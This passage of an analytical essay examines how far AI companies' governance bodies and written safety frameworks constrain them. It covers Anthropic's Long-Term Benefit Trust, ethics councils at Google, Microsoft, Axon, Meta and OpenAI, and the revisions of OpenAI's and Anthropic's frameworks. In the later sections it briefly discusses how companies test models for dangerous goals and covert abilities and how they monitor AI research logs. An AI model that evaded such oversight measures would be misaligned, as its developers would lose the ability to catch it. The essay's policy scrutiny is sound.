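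They could still act after the release. A board can order management to withdraw or restrict a model, although it can't undo harm users have already done with it. Training takes much longer than preparing a launch, so the Trust is probably better placed to affect whether Anthropic trains a dangerous model than to stop one in the week before release.

The board can also dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust can't do this itself. Amodei probably couldn't break a tied vote on his own dismissal, because the tie-breaking rule, according to loops, assumes he has no conflict of interest. But a tied motion normally fails, so he would keep his job.

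### Who can overrule the Trust

When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it called the arrangement experimental and allowed sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders to change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe and said that the required majorities would rise as the Trust gained power. This is a reasonable precaution for an untested institution whose trustees might prove incompetent.

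Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that the failsafe might leave the Trust with no real power. Anthropic hadn't published the trust agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell how large a majority shareholders needed to use it, and a few big investors might be able to reach that majority. The Trust is meant to act against the wishes of people with a great deal of money at stake. Stein-Perlman thought its founding document could easily fail to make that possible, even if the people who wrote it meant well. In his view, Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

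Stein-Perlman was arguing from missing evidence, and he put "maybe" in his title. Anthropic could have answered him by publishing the Trust agreement, but it didn't do so for more than two years. Outsiders had to rely on the company's certificates of incorporation, which Stein-Perlman obtained from the State of Delaware (Willison, 2026).

In the certificate in force in October 2026, loops found nothing that would let other shareholders override the Trust. The certificate allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only if the Trust agreed. Any power to dissolve the Trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. An unpublished voting agreement might also have restricted whom the Trust could appoint.

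On 22 October the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trust operated under undisclosed terms, in an article that appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Four days later Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Critics had asked for this disclosure, but it came when Anthropic was seeking public investors and had a strong reason to explain who controlled the company.

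Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. So Stein-Perlman was right that others could override it, but they are mainly insiders rather than the outside investors he worried about. This is in one way more troubling, because the Trust is most likely to clash with management, and the founders who run Anthropic belong to the group that can overrule it. If Anthropic's employees sided with the chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023, they could vote to overrule the Trust as well as threaten to resign.

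Dario Amodei would still need at least three other founders and enough of the employees' votes. Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so the most influential voters may care less than most about the share price. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. These founders and employees might support the trustees in a dispute about safety, but having no personal financial motive wouldn't make them cautious if they thought Anthropic had to stay ahead of its rivals.

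The Trust should become stronger when most of the founders have left. Their Class F share and the employees' Class E shares will then expire, and the board will divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover harder, but they could also slow down the Trust. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders remove directors on a staggered board only for cause, so the trustees could dismiss directors without cause only if Anthropic's charter preserved that power.

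Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control until well past the point when Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If so, the Trust will be easiest to overrule in the years when Anthropic expects the most dangerous decisions to be made.

### Decisions that outsiders could read

Yoshino and Lemos would prefer an independent body, like their own Oversight Board at Meta, whose published rulings on specific decisions could bind the company. Such a body could order a delay in the disputed release without having to persuade or replace any directors. They also want it to apply standards that the company can't rewrite when they become inconvenient, such as the international human rights law their own board uses.

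Meta's Oversight Board has reportedly issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. A similar body for AI would have a harder job, because Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post, while a mistaken release of an AI model may be irreversible. Human rights law also gives little guidance on how reliably a model must refuse to help with a weapon. The comparison is still useful because anyone can check what the Oversight Board asked for and what Meta did, whereas the public learns whom the Trust has appointed but not what it has advised.

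This secrecy makes it hard to know whether the trustees have ever opposed management. Neither loops nor Yoshino and Lemos mention a public disagreement between trustees and management, though both criticise the Trust's lack of openness and would have had reason to bring one up. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees agreed with management, got their way in private, or were overruled, for example on the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Outsiders would need to see the trustees' advice and management's replies to know how much the trustees have done, because the trust agreement can show only what they are allowed to do.

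## What became of the safety and ethics councils at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Axon?

Most of these councils could only advise, and several ended after a serious disagreement. Meta's Oversight Board is the main exception, because its rulings on individual posts still bind the company. The table also includes a newer advisory council at OpenAI, which objected to a product in 2026.

| Body | Power | What tested it | What became of it |
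|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | Reportedly, control of any future human-level AI | DeepMind's bid for legal independence from Google | Unknown |
| Google's outside council | Advice | A staff revolt over its membership | Google closed it |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team | Advice to product teams | A rush to launch new AI products | Microsoft cut it |
| Axon's ethics board | Advice, and a promise of consultation | Taser-armed drones for schools | Nine members resigned |
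| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding rulings on posts, advice on policy | Changes to Meta's rules on speech | Still issuing rulings |
| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Advice | Erotic conversations in ChatGPT | Still advising in April 2026 |

### Google and DeepMind

DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of selling their company to Google in 2014. The board was supposed to oversee AI work across all of Google's divisions, according to a Forbes article quoted by Mind Matters (2019). 9to5Google cites a report in *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, that a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement gave the board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas) that DeepMind created. Google and DeepMind would not name the board's members.

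If *1843* is right, this may be the greatest formal authority any AI company has promised a safety body. But the board would get control only once AGI existed, and people disagree about what would count as AGI. A company could train and sell increasingly capable models for years while saying that none of them was AGI.

DeepMind's leaders later sought a stronger guarantee by negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure. They argued that a single company shouldn't control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended without agreement. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and the combined unit builds Google's commercial Gemini models. Google hasn't published the 2014 agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it still has any force.

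Google's outside council of 2019 had the much more modest job of advising on difficult uses of AI, such as facial recognition. Its eight members included Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James's appointment because of her views on transgender people and immigration. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew, and Google closed the council before it had met. The petitioners affected Google's plans more than any council member did, and Google never had to decide whether to take the council's advice.

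Google DeepMind now relies on internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president Helen King, reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the council's role as "advising and partnering" with research and product teams. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of more advanced systems and recommends safety measures, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

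Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) says that a less well-known group, DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "approves model releases". If a launch can't go ahead without that approval, the forum has more formal authority than either of the councils. The update also mentions an AGI Futures Council, which makes recommendations about long-term risks and opportunities and consists of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

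There is a little evidence that a committee inside DeepMind has affected a release. Schuett and colleagues report that an earlier body, the Institutional Review Committee, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They don't report any dispute over the release, though, and helping to plan a release that everyone wants is much easier than stopping one.

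### Microsoft

Microsoft set up its Aether Committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) in 2017 to advise senior leaders on the challenges and opportunities of AI. Its members are Microsoft employees. The committee can't block a product, but Eric Horvitz, the senior researcher who helped to found it, said in 2018 that Microsoft had given up significant sales because of its recommendations. He didn't name the customers, so it's hard to check how much Microsoft gave up.

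In 2019 Microsoft added an Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules and reviews sensitive uses of AI. The rules have affected Microsoft's products. When the company introduced a new version of them in 2022, it said it would withdraw tools that claimed to infer people's emotions from their faces.

A third group, Ethics and Society, helped product designers apply Microsoft's principles. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, and that Microsoft had since laid off the remaining seven. Microsoft had launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. According to Platformer, an executive told the team after the reorganisation that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly.

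Microsoft replied that it was still investing in responsible AI, and it kept both Aether and the Office of Responsible AI. It may have moved some of the work elsewhere. But product teams need people who can explain how a rule applies to a particular feature, and Microsoft cut a team that did this just as it was adding AI to many of its products. Outsiders who looked only at Aether and the office would have missed the change. Microsoft also shared a review body with OpenAI at the time, the Deployment Safety Board, which reportedly had trouble getting access to a model before launch.

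### Axon

Axon makes police body cameras and the Taser, an electric stun weapon. *Axon Ethics Board members resign* (Henriquez, 2022) reports that the company's AI ethics board advised on the ethical implications of its products and included experts in computer science, privacy, policing and civil liberties. Sources differ on whether the board had 11, 12 or 13 members. It had no veto, but Axon had committed to consulting it.

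For a few years, Axon's AI ethics board seemed to influence the company. In 2019 Axon accepted the board's advice not to put facial recognition in its body cameras. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members who left say they saw their influence in some of the company's decisions "for a time".

In May 2022 Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against a pilot of Project ION, a Taser that could be attached to drones or robots. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. About a week after the shooting, Axon announced that it would develop the weapon for schools and other places at risk of mass shootings. According to Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, a summary of a report by the board members who resigned, the board had never evaluated that use.

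Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine must have supported it. That person presumably objected either to using the weapon in schools or to how Axon had treated the board. The Policing Project's press release, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), accuses the company of having "bypassed" its commitment to consult the board.

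Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, had compared the drones to fire sprinklers, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). He presented the announcement as the start of a public dialogue. Barry Friedman, a law professor on the board, answered that Axon was "jumping over the head of the board." He said there was no emergency, because the company couldn't have a product ready for a couple of years. Both men's comments appear in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Smith said it was unfortunate that the members had left before Axon could answer their technical questions.

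Axon halted the project. The resignations probably helped, but many other people had complained too. EFF, a digital rights group, thanked both the board and everyone who had spoken out on social media, and described the plan as thwarted "for now" (EFF, 2022). Jennifer Lynch, an EFF lawyer, was one of the nine board members who had resigned.

In late 2022 Axon announced a new panel, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which, according to Schuett and colleagues, gives feedback on a limited number of products. In 2023 Axon bought a maker of military drones. The purchase didn't break any promise to keep Tasers off drones, but Axon was clearly still interested in the technology. The resigning members' report describes Axon as still pushing for the weapon after the halt.

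### Meta

The Oversight Board hears appeals about whether particular posts may stay on Facebook and Instagram. Its members are outsiders with other careers, many of them lawyers, scholars, journalists or former politicians. Meta pays for the board through a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the members. Meta put in $130 million at the start and in 2022 promised another $150 million. The trust makes it harder for Meta to punish the board for an unwelcome ruling by immediately cutting off its money. But Meta appointed the trustees, and the board will eventually need more money from Meta.

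Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to reply to the board's recommendations, such as changes to policy. In 2023, the board reviewed a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence. Meta had left the video up as newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to remove it and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

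In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Oversight Board complained in April that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published nothing to show that it had first examined the risks to human rights. The board could still rule on individual posts, but Meta had changed the rules for billions of others without the board's consent. A safety body at an AI company could have the same problem if management is free to rewrite the framework that the body enforces.

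The board was still working in July 2026. Yoshino and Lemos count 200 or so binding decisions, about three a month since its first rulings in January 2021. The board says 75% of its recommendations, or about 225, have been adopted. That figure counts a small clarification the same as a major reform, and partial adoption can leave out the part Meta would have found most burdensome. The board still has a far better public record than any other body in this section.

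Yoshino and Lemos, who want AI companies to copy much of this structure, acknowledge that moderating content differs from governing AI. The differences make binding power over model releases much harder to obtain. Removing one post costs Meta almost nothing, while an AI company that delays a flagship model could lose a great deal of revenue and its lead over a rival. The Oversight Board's members can read or watch the disputed post themselves, but to judge a model they would need confidential test results and the expertise to interpret them.

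The Oversight Board normally rules on a post after Meta has left it up or taken it down, and it may take up to 90 days over an ordinary case. A body that reviewed models would have to decide before launch, often within days. It also couldn't review only a sample of cases, as the board does, because a release it skipped might be dangerous.

### OpenAI's well-being council

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which advises on what healthy interactions with AI look like for people of all ages. Its members include psychologists, a former paediatrician and a professor who studies technology and mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states the limits of the council's power: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

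Within hours, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to verified adults. OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it planned to go ahead.

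The worry about minors was well founded, because OpenAI's age-estimation system had at times misidentified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate could have let about 12 million of them past the age check.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode but said it was still coming. On 26 March it confirmed that the plan was on hold indefinitely. The AFP report in The Star, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), attributes the pressure to employees, who questioned whether the product fitted OpenAI's mission, and to investors, who thought the possible profit didn't justify the damage to the company's reputation. It doesn't mention the council. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* also notes the council's earlier opposition. In September, Crítica's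 *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date.

The council got what it wanted, at least for now, but it's hard to say how much it contributed. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before making a decision, which is close to what had worried the council. But the company had heard those worries in January and carried on. By late March it was also dropping side projects, and the council's warning had appeared in the press. My best guess is that the warning gave investors and employees a stronger argument, and that their opposition mattered more than the council's vote.

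### What resigning achieved

Axon is the only company here that dropped a plan after its advisers resigned together over it. The circumstances were unusually favourable to the advisers. The nine left within days of the announcement, while reporters were already covering it, and could explain exactly which commitment they thought Axon had broken. The weapon was also years from being ready, so Axon gave up little by halting it. An AI company with a finished model and customers waiting would have much more to lose.

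The nine also lost their influence over Axon's later decisions when they resigned. When it bought the drone maker a year later, they could criticise the purchase only as outsiders. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality may be the first to leave, and then nobody remains to argue for it. A threat to resign can avoid this problem, but only if management believes it. Members who have stayed after being ignored several times will probably struggle to convince management.

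OpenAI's well-being advisers didn't have to make that choice in public. In April, Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online safety programme, still described their council as guiding the company's work, so the council had outlasted the dispute. Its members can object again if OpenAI revives adult mode, but the company can ignore them as it did before.

Employees can put more pressure on a company than outside advisers can, because the company needs them to build its products. Google's staff helped to end a council in just over a week, and OpenAI's staff helped to bring back a chief executive in four days, but neither group was defending a safety body. An adviser who wants to stop a release may do better by persuading the company's engineers than by resigning.

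### Internal councils and missing records

Google's Launch Review forum and Responsibility and Safety Council do not publish their decisions, so nobody outside the company can say how often the forum has refused to approve a model or whether management has ever overruled the council. Microsoft describes some of its reviews of sensitive uses in public reports, but it chooses the examples. The known failures are mostly at bodies with outside members, partly because outsiders can resign publicly and explain why, while employees who lose an argument on an internal council usually keep working at the company.

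The lack of public conflict could mean that internal councils prevent bad launches early or that they rarely object to anything. Google could publish how many releases the forum reviewed each year, how many it delayed or refused, and how often someone more senior reversed its decision. Those figures would help show which explanation is right without revealing product secrets.

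## Do written safety frameworks bind the companies that publish them?

Safety frameworks bind the companies that publish them only loosely, because each company interprets its own framework and can amend it. But a framework is public, so outsiders can compare it with what the company did, which they can't do with an internal council's private meetings. Frameworks have led companies to pay for new safeguards, but it is much less clear that one has ever made a company give up something it badly wanted.

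### From a threat to a decision

Most frameworks have similar parts. The table follows one danger, help with cyberattacks, through OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Part | OpenAI's rule for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Threat | Attacks that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| "High" threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
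| "Critical" threshold | With no human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Test | Automated evaluations, then a closer investigation if needed |
| Required safeguard | At High, protection against misuse before release; at Critical, a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
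| Decision-maker | Management, on the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG's) advice |
| Exception | A rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Amendment | OpenAI can rewrite the text |

For each automated test, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The SAG receives the results in a report. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for more research, such as having human experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The score alone doesn't determine the group's decision, because the group also considers how good the tests were and any other evidence.

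If the model has crossed the High threshold, the SAG needs a second report on safeguards. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well the protection works, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

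The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI gives no figure for how small the remaining risk must be. One SAG member might accept a 1% chance that a safeguard fails, while another might insist on 0.01%, and both could say they were following the framework. The ailabwatch newsletter post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* prefers this version to the previous one, but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it rarely states how sure OpenAI has to be.

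On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that test results from the previous few days had led it to conclude the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in its Astra model. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. The slowdown that Axios reported in August makes Astra one of the clearest cases of a framework affecting a model before release.

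However, OpenAI could end the halt by specifying safeguards that it considered good enough. The framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree. A halt could therefore last anywhere from a few hours to months, depending on how seriously management takes the problem.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 18 August 2026) reported that the company was working on a rewrite and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical.

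OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the rewrite by mid-November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, explains how the company contains models during research, monitors them when employees use them, and protects against misuse after release. It appears to describe OpenAI's practices rather than replace the Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

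OpenAI didn't break a promise, because it had only said that it expected to revise the text in time. It may also be sensible not to rush permanent rules after a serious incident. But until the new version appears, the published framework has no detailed standard for the most dangerous models, and outsiders have to infer OpenAI's current standard from its announcements.

### What each company promises to stop

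The next table compares four companies. The Google DeepMind and Meta entries describe their 2025 texts, and later versions may differ.

| Company and text | What must stop | Who decides | What a competitor's conduct can excuse | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release at High, and development at Critical, without adequate safeguards | Management | Weaker safeguards, if they still protect better than the competitor's | OpenAI |
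| Anthropic, July 2026 | Development and deployment, but only in two situations that depend on competitors | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Going ahead without meeting the standard Anthropic recommends for the industry | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | General release of a model at a critical capability level, until Google approves the safety case | Google's internal governance bodies | Some measures are recommendations to the whole industry, which work only if others adopt them too | Google |
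| Meta, 2025 | Development, if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe that Meta can't prevent | Senior managers | A danger may not count if other models already make it possible | Meta |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach in its August 2025 framework and set numerical conditions for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass the honesty test, so a precise threshold can still be a weak one.

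OpenAI's competitor exception is fairly narrow. To weaken its own safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. If OpenAI followed these conditions, outsiders would at least know it had used the exception.

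Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes much further, making any duty to delay a highly capable model depend on competitors' conduct. A highly capable model is one that reaches the company's threshold for automating AI research. The policy requires a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it must delay until its own are at least as good.

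If one serious competitor is careless, neither duty applies. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing, but it would be free to continue. This is probably the usual situation. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic will rarely have a clear lead. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

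Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. But if their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already create, both bodies must approve the risk report. This is the closest the trustees come to a veto over a particular decision. Management approves the report first, though, and so has a lot of influence over how much the case seems to depend on competitors.

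### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in less than three years.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised a pause if safeguards weren't ready for the next level of capability |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a general case that a model was far enough from a threshold; added a threshold for AI research |
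| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; stopped promising to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrowed the list of attackers that its security had to withstand |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the unconditional pledge to pause; added public goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and said Anthropic could still choose to pause |
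| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a risk report |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter, while others relaxed a rule that Anthropic had found hard to meet. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Version 2.0 extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed testing, which is plausible. The three-day delay did little harm, but a company that can double its own deadline after missing it isn't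 under much pressure to meet the next one.

The timing of version 2.2 is more awkward. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed its "ASL-3" security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many users getting round the model's safeguards, so theft by a few employees mattered much less. The argument may be right, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made the change long before it needed to meet the standard.

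Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

It also replaces lists of required controls for future models with arguments that the risk is low enough. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case about misaligned models into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. These arguments are more informative than a checklist, but an outsider can more easily say that a control is missing than that an argument has failed.

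### The case for dropping the pledge

Anthropic argues against pausing alone because the least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful ones might no longer be able to do useful safety research. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring all leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, so that careful companies wouldn't lose commercially, according to the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

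The argument holds only if a careful company's pause leads a careless rival to add more risk than the pause removes. Suppose the careful company's next model would add 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe and the rival's would add 4. If the careful company pauses and the rival doesn't change its plans, the total added risk falls from 5 points to 4. The pause increases the total only if the rival's contribution rises above 5, for example because the rival wins more customers and rushes, or because the careful company can no longer share safety research that the rival uses. This could happen, but Anthropic's policy doesn't estimate how likely it is. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

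Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt the company. In a debate described in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of Encode listed the change among his complaints about Anthropic, saying the new version abandons "unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered with a list of Anthropic's actions, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological questions very aggressively. Mowshowitz agrees that the listed actions required large sacrifices from Anthropic, though he thinks other considerations forced it to take several of them.

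Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for safety, but it's a weaker defence of the policy. A binding promise should let outsiders predict what a company will do even if they don't trust its managers. Under version 3.0, outsiders again have to rely on the managers' judgement.

### Less than nine months later

The old pledge might soon have become very expensive. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, shortly before its public listing, Anthropic told American regulators that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

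A company meets this threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic doesn't think is close. It can also meet the threshold if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best earlier period without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the speedup, and likely that progress will accelerate further.

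"Twice as fast" means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, normal progress makes AI training 9 times as effective in a year, because the company uses 3 times as much computing power and its methods become 3 times as efficient. Two years of this would make training 81 times as effective (9 × 9), so the threshold is an 81-fold improvement in one year, not the 18-fold improvement you would get by doubling 9.

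METR had already examined the question in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. In the example above, that would mean improving about 76 times instead of 81, and no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to make that difference meaningful. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold by then.

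Anthropic had also changed the definition on 8 July, a week before the date that METR examined. It clarified that steady or slowing overall progress wouldn't meet the threshold, even if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". That explanation is reasonable, and the company declared the threshold met four months later anyway. But it is hard to check whether a company is following its own rule if the company keeps changing the rule during the check.

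Outsiders also can't check the forecasts behind Anthropic's decision. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that its heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to verify, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Versions 2.1 and 2.2 had a similar threshold for "dramatic acceleration", backed by the pledge to pause. If Anthropic had kept those rules, it would probably have had to show in November that its safeguards were adequate, or stop. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold triggers a set of company plans:

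- ambitious research projects on security
- logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats
- systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous goals
- risk reports with at least one outside reviewer

These plans could reduce the risk considerably, and an outside review gives the public information it wouldn't otherwise have. None of them requires Anthropic to wait, and the delay it announced in November was voluntary.

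The critics are therefore largely right about the pledge to pause. Anthropic removed it when it was still easy to keep, before anyone could see whether the company would honour it. But some of the policy's thresholds had already changed how Anthropic released its models, so it would be wrong to conclude that the policy never constrained the company.

### Studies of what the promises require

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) sorts the framework's statements by whether they demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow an action. It also compares the risks the framework covers with a large catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. The paper finds that the framework calls for OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of those risks, encourages the release of models with moderately dangerous capabilities, and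 allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

The point about the chief executive is the most important, and OpenAI's text supports it, because management can reject the SAG's advice. The narrow coverage matters less, because OpenAI deliberately limits the framework to severe harms that meet five conditions, such as being measurable and hard to reverse, and handles many other risks elsewhere. A study of a text also can't show how managers behave, since they may do more than the text requires.

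*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how companies behaved. It scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the American government from 2023 onwards, applying a detailed rubric to their public disclosures. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model. The average score for that was 17%, and 11 companies got zero.

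The researchers could give credit only for what companies had disclosed, so a zero means that the public had no way of knowing whether a company had kept its promise. Some companies that scored zero may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks without grading them. By March 2025, METR had found twelve companies with published policies. It identified shared features such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights, and conditions for stopping deployment or development. METR helped develop the idea of such policies and depends on companies for access, so it had some reason to be generous. The comparison shows how the texts resemble each other, but a company can easily adopt another's headings without doing the same work.

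The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter control of AI, takes a harsher view. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, outside experts graded eight companies using published information and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and xAI and Meta got D. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute chose both the experts and the questions, so the grades partly reflect its priorities. Companies with more detailed frameworks did better, but graders who rely on published documents would tend to produce that result whether or not the frameworks worked.

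### Late and missing reports

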